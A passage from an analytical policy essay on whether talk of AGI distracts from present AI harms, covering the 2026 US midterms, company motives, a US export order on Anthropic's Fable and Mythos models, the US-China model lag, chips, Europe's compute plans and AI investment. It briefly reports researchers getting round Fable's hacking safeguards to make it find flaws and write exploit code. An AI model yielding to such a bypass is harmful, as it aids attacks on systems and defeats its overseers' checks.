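People worried about different harms have also worked together. In 2025 the AI industry sought a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which would have blocked rules on both discrimination and catastrophe. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew report that draws on a Politico investigation, says the fight against the ban brought together consumer groups, opponents of monopoly and AI engineers who feared the technology that had made them rich.

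### The 2026 midterm campaigns

In the run-up to the American midterm elections of November 2026, people were talking about AGI more than ever. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in September and written that colleagues there believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If such talk left no attention for other problems, we would expect candidates to have said little about AI's ordinary effects.

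WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. Democrats ran 659 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres in this election, after running none between 2020 and 2024, according to ynet. A Washington Post study cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to mostly negative in 2026. Candidates complained about electricity prices, water, land and how few jobs data centres provided.

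Voters also decided on data centres directly in 41 local ballot measures, all but one of which went against the data centres (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). The total makes the movement look broader than it was. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules.

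It is less clear how much any of this mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, in which fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important. Yet ynet cites exit polls in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor. Both figures could be right, because an issue can matter to many people even if almost none of them consider it the most important. One of the lawyers in WilmerHale's *Data Centers And The 2026 Midterms* (2026) called data centres a proxy for voters' broader worries about costs and inflation.

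People whose main fear was catastrophe ran and helped to fund some of the campaigning on everyday problems, though that fear is supposed to suppress discussion of them. ynet reports that advocates of AI safety succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and noisy data centres. Groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections, while groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million. Anthropic, whose leaders often warn about losing control of AI, gave $40 million to one of the groups that favoured regulation.

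The resignation at Anthropic had a similar effect. Democrats responded by demanding new AI regulation, and the proposals now under discussion cover much more than the risk of extinction. WilmerHale expects bills on eight subjects. Three mainly concern the most powerful models (their safety, incident reporting and "kill switches"). The other five are children's chatbots, algorithmic pricing, job losses, the energy costs of data centres and chip exports. This is one law firm's forecast, not a count of bills, but it suggests that Congress is able to consider more than AGI.

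The campaigns are strong evidence that the public can attend to present problems while experts argue about AGI. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some of those problems would have received more attention without that argument. They also show that it matters which problem a critic has in mind. Electricity bills got a great deal of attention, perhaps partly because of AGI, since some of the money for data centres comes from investors who expect it. Mensch's worry about a few powerful companies also got attention. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who won by running against AI billionaires.

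WilmerHale's summary of what candidates campaigned on doesn't mention discrimination, which was central to the complaints of 2023. AGI is unlikely to be the reason, because the campaigns weren't about AGI either. If discrimination lost attention to anything in 2026, it was probably to other present-day problems, such as electricity bills. Nearly everyone pays for electricity, while fewer people are rejected for a job or a loan by an algorithm, and those who are may never find out why.

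### Who gains from each message

Much of the argument about distraction is about motives. A 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that Sam Altman, who warns about a world transformed by AGI, founded Worldcoin, a company that sells a way to prove one's identity in such a world.

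Companies do have this motive, but people disagree about what it should lead them to say. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. The reaction to the September resignation supports their argument. But a company might still welcome regulation that it can afford and smaller rivals can't, as LeCun suspects.

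The companies' political spending also doesn't fit the claim that executives talk about AGI to obtain rules that protect them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects AGI soon, yet he helps to fund Leading the Future, which spent millions to oppose Alex Bores, the author of New York's law on the most powerful models. Anthropic, which has much the same product and similar expectations of AGI, funds the other side.

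People who dismiss the danger have financial interests too. Fewer European governments and firms would buy Mistral's models if they thought powerful models were too dangerous to spread widely. Nvidia would lose money if governments limited how many chips a company could use or where Nvidia could send them. But both companies can also gain from excitement about AGI. Some of Nvidia's customers buy chips to build AGI, and Mistral is working towards it too, so it would be easy to find a financial motive for almost anything Huang or Mensch said about AGI.

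Arguments from motive are unhelpful because both sides have motives. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, the claim that AI is dangerous and the claim that it is safe would both be refuted. Whether an AI system can escape its operators' control depends on the system and its surroundings, and researchers can study those without considering anyone's motives.

Motive does matter when someone's word is our only evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain model is dangerous, and its developer warns you that it is. If the developer had an 80% chance of issuing the warning whether or not the model was dangerous, your estimate should stay at 10%. If the chance was 80% for a dangerous model and 40% for a safe one, your estimate should rise to about 18%. So a motive can make a warning useless as evidence without making it false.

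By the same reasoning, statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Someone who resigns from Anthropic to warn about AI gives up a very well-paid job, which is some evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can be wrong. Mensch's admission that AI agents do unexpected things is more informative than his remarks about science fiction, because it doesn't help him sell agents. The same caution applies to research. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper's examples are therefore worth checking, and most are easy to look up.

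### Whether the dismissal is the real distraction

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Anyone who wants to dismiss a risk to the whole species therefore needs a very strong case. Price thinks Nature's editors didn't have one and calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

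Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice to delay the launch, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers estimated that it was closer to 1 in 100. Price concludes that institutions should expect unwelcome warnings and ignore attacks on the motives of the people who give them, unless those motives affect how credible the warning is.

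Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. Even if those researchers were exaggerating a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times his limit.

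The comparison is loose, since airlines accept their risk on every flight, while humanity would presumably build its first AGI only once. A more serious objection is that this kind of reasoning could justify almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price accepts the point in general but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. He's right about that, though experts disagree widely and have no track record of predicting extinctions.

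The principle is good for showing that a risk deserves attention but of little use for deciding how much. That also depends on whether the attention would achieve anything. If nobody knew how to make a future system safer, governments might do more good by spending another billion dollars on preventing fraud or improving hospital software, no matter how bad the possible catastrophe.

Price's argument is a good reply to critics of AGI talk who dismiss extreme risks as science fiction. It is much weaker against Bengio, who rejects the concept of AGI but takes the dangers seriously.

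The claim that dismissing AGI distracts people from severe risks is also causal, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the original claim. The aftermath of the midterms provides some. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that Democrats now have to pass AI policies that affect how voters feel in their daily lives. Voters can notice a lower electricity bill but not a catastrophe that a safety test prevented. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) judges that bills on children's online safety and chip exports have the best chance of becoming law. Campaigners who won votes by talking about data centres may have a mandate to act on data centres but little else.

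That hasn't happened yet. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass tough safety standards for the most powerful models within months. National Law Review also expects such legislation to gain momentum, but warns that a presidential veto or divisions among Democrats could block it. Still, if Congress runs short of time in 2027, it could as easily drop the rules about catastrophe as those about everyday harm.

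## Geopolitics: dependence, rivalry and control of access

Dependence on foreign AI is one of the problems that AGI talk supposedly hides. Most countries rely on AI that a few American companies run on their own servers, and the American government can order those companies to stop serving foreigners. In June 2026 it did so for the first time. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so nobody could use its best public model for 19 days.

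### The order and how it ended

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. There were about 150 of these organisations, in more than 15 countries, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

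At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. The company's older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #175* that the company had 90 minutes' notice.

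The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models Anthropic tested on the same problem could write that code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but if it is right, the ability that alarmed the government was already available to anyone who downloaded Kimi K2.7. Officials may still have feared that a way around the safeguards that worked for minor flaws would also work for serious ones, since the underlying model was better at hacking than almost any human expert.

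On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

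### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Commerce relied on. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That risk was plausible for a model this good at hacking. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the order required a licence for foreigners from every country, including civilians in allied countries such as Canada.

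It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on an American server. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate it. Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, which engineers call distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the same rules let a foreigner in the United States have a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover the original code from it.

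One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

If courts accept Commerce's reading of the law, the government could use it to cut foreigners off from many other cloud services. That would worry a European ministry that keeps its files on an American company's computers, regardless of anyone's view on AGI. Open-weight models are a large gap in this power. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that they have so far not faced such restrictions, because nobody can contain them after publication.

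### How Europe responded

According to Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI with electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.

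The European Commission was more restrained. It agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said that precautions "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). At a G7 summit that week, President Macron of France said it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*).

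Several delegations talked with the American commerce secretary about a "trusted partner" status that would give approved countries and companies access to restricted models. The summit ended without an agreement. The Next Web reported that EU leaders had never intended to confront President Trump over the order. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

Many of the politicians who wanted a European alternative had Mistral in mind. Mensch admitted that week that his company did not yet have the best language models. Its top model had ranked about 47th of 60 in an Estonian study of how well models filter out Russian disinformation. A French ministry that switches to Mistral will be safer from an American order but perhaps more exposed to Russian propaganda.

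### What the episode says about AGI

The order was a strong example of what Mensch had warned about for two years, that the United States could turn off the models Europe relies on. But it came about because officials feared what a frontier model could do, so a European government that had dismissed those fears as science fiction would have been less prepared for it. In this case, concern about dangerous AI drew attention to Europe's dependence instead of distracting from it.

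The order was motivated by a fear of hacking, which doesn't require AGI. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption software until the 1990s, though nobody thought that software was intelligent. The order is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will change the world.

The shutdown is slightly better evidence about whether people can control AI. A government took one of the world's most capable models offline within hours, much as Mensch says people can, but it could not have done the same to an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7.

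The harm was limited because Anthropic's customers could go back to its previous model or use a rival's. They lost a few months of progress, which is a nuisance for most hospitals. If AI begins to improve much faster, a few months of progress will be worth more, and a similar order could do far more damage. An order that covered every American model and cloud service would be a disaster even if AI never improved again. Governments can therefore prepare for a complete cut-off without forecasting AGI, but they need some forecast to decide how much to pay for access to the latest model.

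### Invention and diffusion

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one whose ordinary firms learn to use it, regardless of who invented it. He reasons that the benefits of such technologies arrive late and are spread across the whole economy. He therefore disputes the common assumption that the country that invents the best AI will gain the most from it. His account also differs from the usual one, in which a country becomes dominant by taking over a new industry early and keeping the profits.

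In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which American firms used to make products such as guns and bicycles from interchangeable parts. American colleges had trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers, and Ding thinks this mattered more than having the best scientists. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding thinks this was because computing spread more widely through the American economy, which had more people trained to write software.

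Ding applies the same test to China. He thinks observers overestimate its power because they count papers, patents and famous companies. In his view, China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that its firms have adopted new technologies much more slowly than its researchers have developed them. He advises the United States to train more ordinary AI engineers and worry less about who has the best model. China's government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and devices in use across more than 70% of the economy's key areas by 2027.

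Chinese models lead on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, while American models lead in app downloads, with 81% in the third quarter. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. In the latest week measured by 3 December, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of its tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and American laboratories for 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Price explains much of the Chinese lead there. In July an average test task cost $2.75 with Fable, 95 cents with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 4 cents with DeepSeek's most capable model, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

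These figures also measure whose models people use, while Ding's argument is about how widely each country uses AI. An American firm that cuts its costs with a free Chinese model raises American productivity, and the Chinese laboratory may earn nothing from it. If Ding is right, the spread of Chinese models in the United States could even help the country, provided the models are secure. Data showing that Chinese factories, banks and hospitals use AI less than American ones would support his claim of a Chinese deficit.

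Ding's argument fits the normal-technology view because both rely on diffusion being slow. A country that starts a few years late can still win if everyone needs decades to reorganise their factories. But his evidence comes from three industrial revolutions whose technologies could not do research or help firms adopt them, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could do these things.

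### What a lead of a few months is worth

The best American and Chinese models are now only months apart. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177.

Other estimates are somewhat larger. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind in the summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for 2026, but six to seven for hacking. Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure, since Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

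People who expect slow change can regard all of these gaps as trivial. A manufacturer that needs ten years to reorganise its factories would lose less than 3% of that time by starting with a model 93 days older. On the rapid-transformation view, AI might go from helping with research to outperforming every expert within a year or two. If that took one year, 93 days would be about a quarter of the transition.

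The same lead in time can also become a much larger lead in ability. Suppose that a follower stays *L* months behind and that ability doubles every *D* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured ability by the length of task a model can complete, and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months on Mozilla's estimate, which makes them 1.7 times as capable. If the lag stayed the same while progress accelerated, the difference would grow quickly:

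| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage with a lead of 4.4 months |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 4.6 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |

Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was probably about six months behind, a smaller gap than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

The lag might change. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also estimated that they were doubling every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. This is unlikely to be a good forecast, because part of their speed comes from distillation, and a laboratory can't overtake a rival just by copying it.

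However, these estimates may understate the American lead, because they compare only models that the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and they would use their strongest for their own research. Outsiders therefore can't measure the gap that matters most to the rapid-transformation view. That gap would probably widen if American companies stopped releasing their best models, since Chinese laboratories would have less to copy.

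A country with a large advantage in AI would still have to turn it into power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Someone who expects rapid transformation could reply that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might design better versions of itself. If it does, the leader could pull further ahead, and its rival might not catch up as the Soviet Union did. The leader might also use its advantage in hacking to slow its rival down.

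People who fear losing control of AI have another reason to value a lead, because it gives the leader time to be careful. A company that is a year ahead can run six months of extra safety tests and stay ahead, whereas one that is 93 days ahead would fall behind. A thief could also erase the lead in an afternoon. In the scenario "AI 2027", Chinese agents steal the leading American model, and the resulting race gives both sides a reason to cut corners on safety.

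A government needs a view on AGI to judge how much the gap matters, though not to measure it. If AI research is about to accelerate sharply, the United States has good reason to guard its best models closely and try to extend its lead. If not, it would do better to follow Ding's advice and help its own firms use whatever models are available.

### Chips and smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The usual aim is to slow the development of Chinese models, but the supply of chips also limits how many people can use a model once it is trained. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is free to download, yet Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips. The restrictions could therefore slow the diffusion of AI in China as well as its development, and a follower of Ding might support them for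 that reason.

Export controls on chips also have drawbacks. American chipmakers lose sales, Chinese laboratories have responded to the shortage by designing models that need less computing power, and China has a stronger reason to develop its own chips. The importance of this last drawback depends heavily on timing. If AI transforms the world by 2030, it hardly matters that China might have an excellent chip industry in 2036. If the change takes decades, the United States might gain a few years' advantage and then face a stronger competitor for the rest of the century.

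Someone who expects slow change could still support restrictions on chips for weapons or surveillance. But the policy of holding back Chinese AI in general is harder to judge without a view on AGI. Mowshowitz thinks it would be suicidal to respond to good Chinese models by selling China the chips to build better ones. That view makes much more sense if the next few generations of models could be decisive.

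Export controls fail if the chips reach China anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He apologised for falling short of company standards but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*.

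Huang's testimony deserves some weight because it goes against his company's interests, but it doesn't reveal how many chips are being smuggled. Investigators can find that out, and prosecutors can punish smugglers, without knowing when AGI will arrive. Views on AGI matter more in deciding whether to adopt expensive measures, such as requiring every advanced chip to report its location. Such measures might be justified if a few thousand smuggled chips could affect who builds a decisive system. Otherwise, ordinary customs enforcement may be enough.

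### Europe's gigafactories

Europe had begun planning for more independence before the June order. On 3 June the Commission proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, though Nolan reports that the Commission had not decided where the money would come from. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

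In November Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told EU leaders that Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of full technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. The EU's envoy for industrial AI later proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*.

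Mensch told the National Assembly that a gigawatt costs $50 billion. At that price, €30 billion would buy roughly 0.7 gigawatts, and he thinks Europe needs 400. His estimate of Europe's needs is probably far too high, but the seven gigafactories would be small compared with even a much lower estimate.

Whether Europe's AI capacity is too small depends on what it is for. Europe might want it as insurance, so that hospitals and ministries could keep running if the United States cut off access to American models. An open-weight model that is a few months old would be good enough for that, and the EU could work out how much computing power its essential services need without taking a view on AGI. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models rather than try to match American ones. She doubted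 that a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race.

Europe needs far more money to build models as good as the best American ones, and whether to spend it depends on how valuable a lead will be. If superintelligence will arrive soon, as Lample believes, a much larger programme than seven gigafactories would be justified. Wachter's advice is sensible if models a few months apart stay roughly equal in usefulness, but it could be badly wrong if they don't.

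The gigafactories will probably also run mostly on American chips. The United States couldn't remotely delete an open-weight model from a computer in France, but it could refuse to sell France the next generation of processors. Europe would then have time to adapt, because the chips it had already bought would keep working for several years. That is better than losing access in an evening, but Europe would still be far from independent.

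### The cryptography findings

In early December the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause.

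The request resembles the June order in that the American government tried to limit who could benefit from an ability that private companies had developed, and other countries had no formal say. The agency also has a conflict of interest in keeping this secret, because it both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, and an undisclosed weakness helps it spy. Europe's governments have good reason to want the details, whatever they think about AGI.

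The case for secrecy depends on whether it gives defenders enough time. Raschka wrote that the cryptography announcements prompted him to measure how far behind open-weight models were. If Chinese laboratories could repeat the work in about 93 days, a pause at two American companies would achieve little, because replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years. The United States has given itself until 2035 to replace the kinds that a quantum computer could break. The delay may be longer than 93 days, since the companies may have used unreleased models and a rival would need to know where to look.

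In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. This seems right if the weaknesses can be fixed and other laboratories are close to making the same discoveries. Secrecy would make more sense for a flaw that nobody yet knows how to fix. Security researchers have long dealt with this choice by first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing the details later.

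Governments can also settle how to disclose these particular weaknesses without predicting when AGI will arrive. But they need to estimate how quickly AI will find more. A private agreement between one agency and two companies might be enough for a discovery every few years, but if AI starts finding serious weaknesses every month, other governments will need a way to hear about them before their countries' banks do.

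## Industry: investment, supply and work

Some critics say that talk of AGI also hides industrial questions, such as who pays for AI, who profits from it and who loses work. These questions are connected because companies can recover what they spend on AI only from their customers, and some of those customers hope to save the money by hiring fewer people.

### Spending and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Most of it goes on chips and data centres. Bank of America thinks the figure could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

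In the third quarter of 2025, the largest spenders, Google, Meta and Amazon, together had $36 billion left from their operations after paying for such projects. A year later they were $45 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. They have covered the gap with reserves and borrowing, so bondholders now share the risk.

The two leading independent AI companies earn much less than this:

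| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the latest pace | About $50 billion | About $68 billion |
| Recent growth | Roughly none in October and November | 47% in the third quarter |
| Long-term spending commitments | About $750 billion | About $895 billion |
| Funds available | Over $130 billion | About $147 billion, including credit |

OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. Anthropic's revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but its growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and it made a small operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth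 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blames the loss mainly on buying computing power under short-term contracts, which costs much more than under its multi-year deals.

The comparison is rough. OpenAI adds its current subscriptions to a projection of recent usage, while the figure for Anthropic is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Google and Microsoft also make money from AI, but that revenue is hard to separate from their advertising and cloud computing revenue.

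OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend about $1.6 trillion, or 14 years of their combined revenue at the current pace. Oracle, Nvidia and others are counting on that money, so trouble at OpenAI would quickly hurt its suppliers. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in spending within six months. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American firms, none of whom planned to cut their AI budget.

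### Is it a bet on AGI?

In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, Gary Marcus said that society was making a "trillion dollar bet" that AGI is close. R&D World reports that he would prefer more work on specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. His figure now looks low, since four companies will spend nearly $750 billion in 2026 alone. But an investor can pay for a data centre without believing in AGI, if ordinary AI will earn enough to repay the cost.

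Suppose a company spends *K* on equipment that lasts *T* years, and keeps a share *m* of its revenue after paying running costs such as staff and electricity. To get its money back, it needs yearly revenue of

*K* / (*T* × *m*)

If the industry spends $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and keeps half its revenue after running costs, it needs $400 billion in annual revenue to recover the spending. If investors also want a 10% annual return, it needs about $530 billion.

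OpenAI and Anthropic currently earn about $120 billion a year between them. The next table shows how much spending their revenue over the next five years could repay, without interest, if it grew at different rates:

| Growth in revenue each year | Total revenue over five years | Spending it could repay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (slow diffusion) | $1.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 45% | $2.1 trillion | $1 trillion |
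| 100% (rapid automation) | $7.4 trillion | $3.7 trillion |

A trillion dollars therefore doesn't require AGI. Growth of 45% a year would be fast, but Anthropic grew slightly more than that in a single quarter. $400 billion is only about 2.5% of what American employers spend on wages and benefits, which make up roughly half of a $32 trillion economy.

*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, July 2026) cites estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. (Akash Kapur, a fellow at Princeton, is no relation to Sayash Kapoor.) Under the same assumptions as before, repaying that would take $1.6–3.2 trillion a year, equal to 10–20% of American labour costs. AI companies sell worldwide, so the cost would be a smaller share of their customers' total labour costs. Even so, firms seem unlikely to pay that much for an assistant that needs constant supervision.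 Marcus's charge therefore fits planned spending better than spending to date.

Narayanan and Kapur's own estimate is much more pessimistic. They assume a 5% net profit margin and conclude that AI companies would need $16–32 trillion a year in revenue, up to a quarter of the world's output. This seems to count the cost of equipment twice, because net profit is calculated after deducting that cost. An airline that reports a 3% net margin, for example, has already deducted the cost of its planes.

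Some companies ask investors to believe in something close to AGI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also builds AI data centres. According to the blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026), it estimated the potential market for AI in business at $22.7 trillion, or about 70% of American output. That is more than all the wages in the United States. The estimate makes sense only if AI does a large share of the world's office work.

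Rapid progress can also hurt investors. If better chips make the old ones obsolete after three years instead of five, the trillion-dollar example would require $667 billion a year. Models lose value even faster. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before rivals catch up. Writing during the June export order, he added that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the customers a government approves.

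### Memory chips and electricity

People who never use AI can end up paying for part of its expansion. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, which chipmakers produce in many of the same factories as memory for phones and laptops. When AI companies buy more of it, less is left for these devices, and device prices tend to rise. Higher prices are a nuisance in rich countries but matter more in poor ones, where a cheap phone may be someone's only computer and the way they bank.

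A memory shortage can last until chipmakers build more factories, which takes years. A chipmaker has reason to build if it expects AI spending to keep growing, but not if it expects a crash in 2028, because the new factories would open during a glut. The price of a phone in 2029 therefore depends partly on whether chipmakers today expect AI spending to keep growing.

Electricity raises a similar problem. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that they will use about 945 by 2030. The increase is equivalent to using 60 gigawatts continuously. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Mensch quoted, data centres that use this much power would cost $3 trillion, slightly below the range Narayanan and Kapur cite.

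The world can generate that much extra power, but data centres cluster in a few places, where the grid may need new lines and power stations. Power stations last for decades, so if an AI company closes its data centre after five years, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the lines and power stations built to serve it. Regulators can prevent this without predicting how AI will develop. In 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved rules that make new data centres in one utility's area pay, for up to 12 years, for most of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. The rules keep households from paying for that unused capacity if AI doesn't boom, and the company loses nothing if it does.

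### Competition and lock-in

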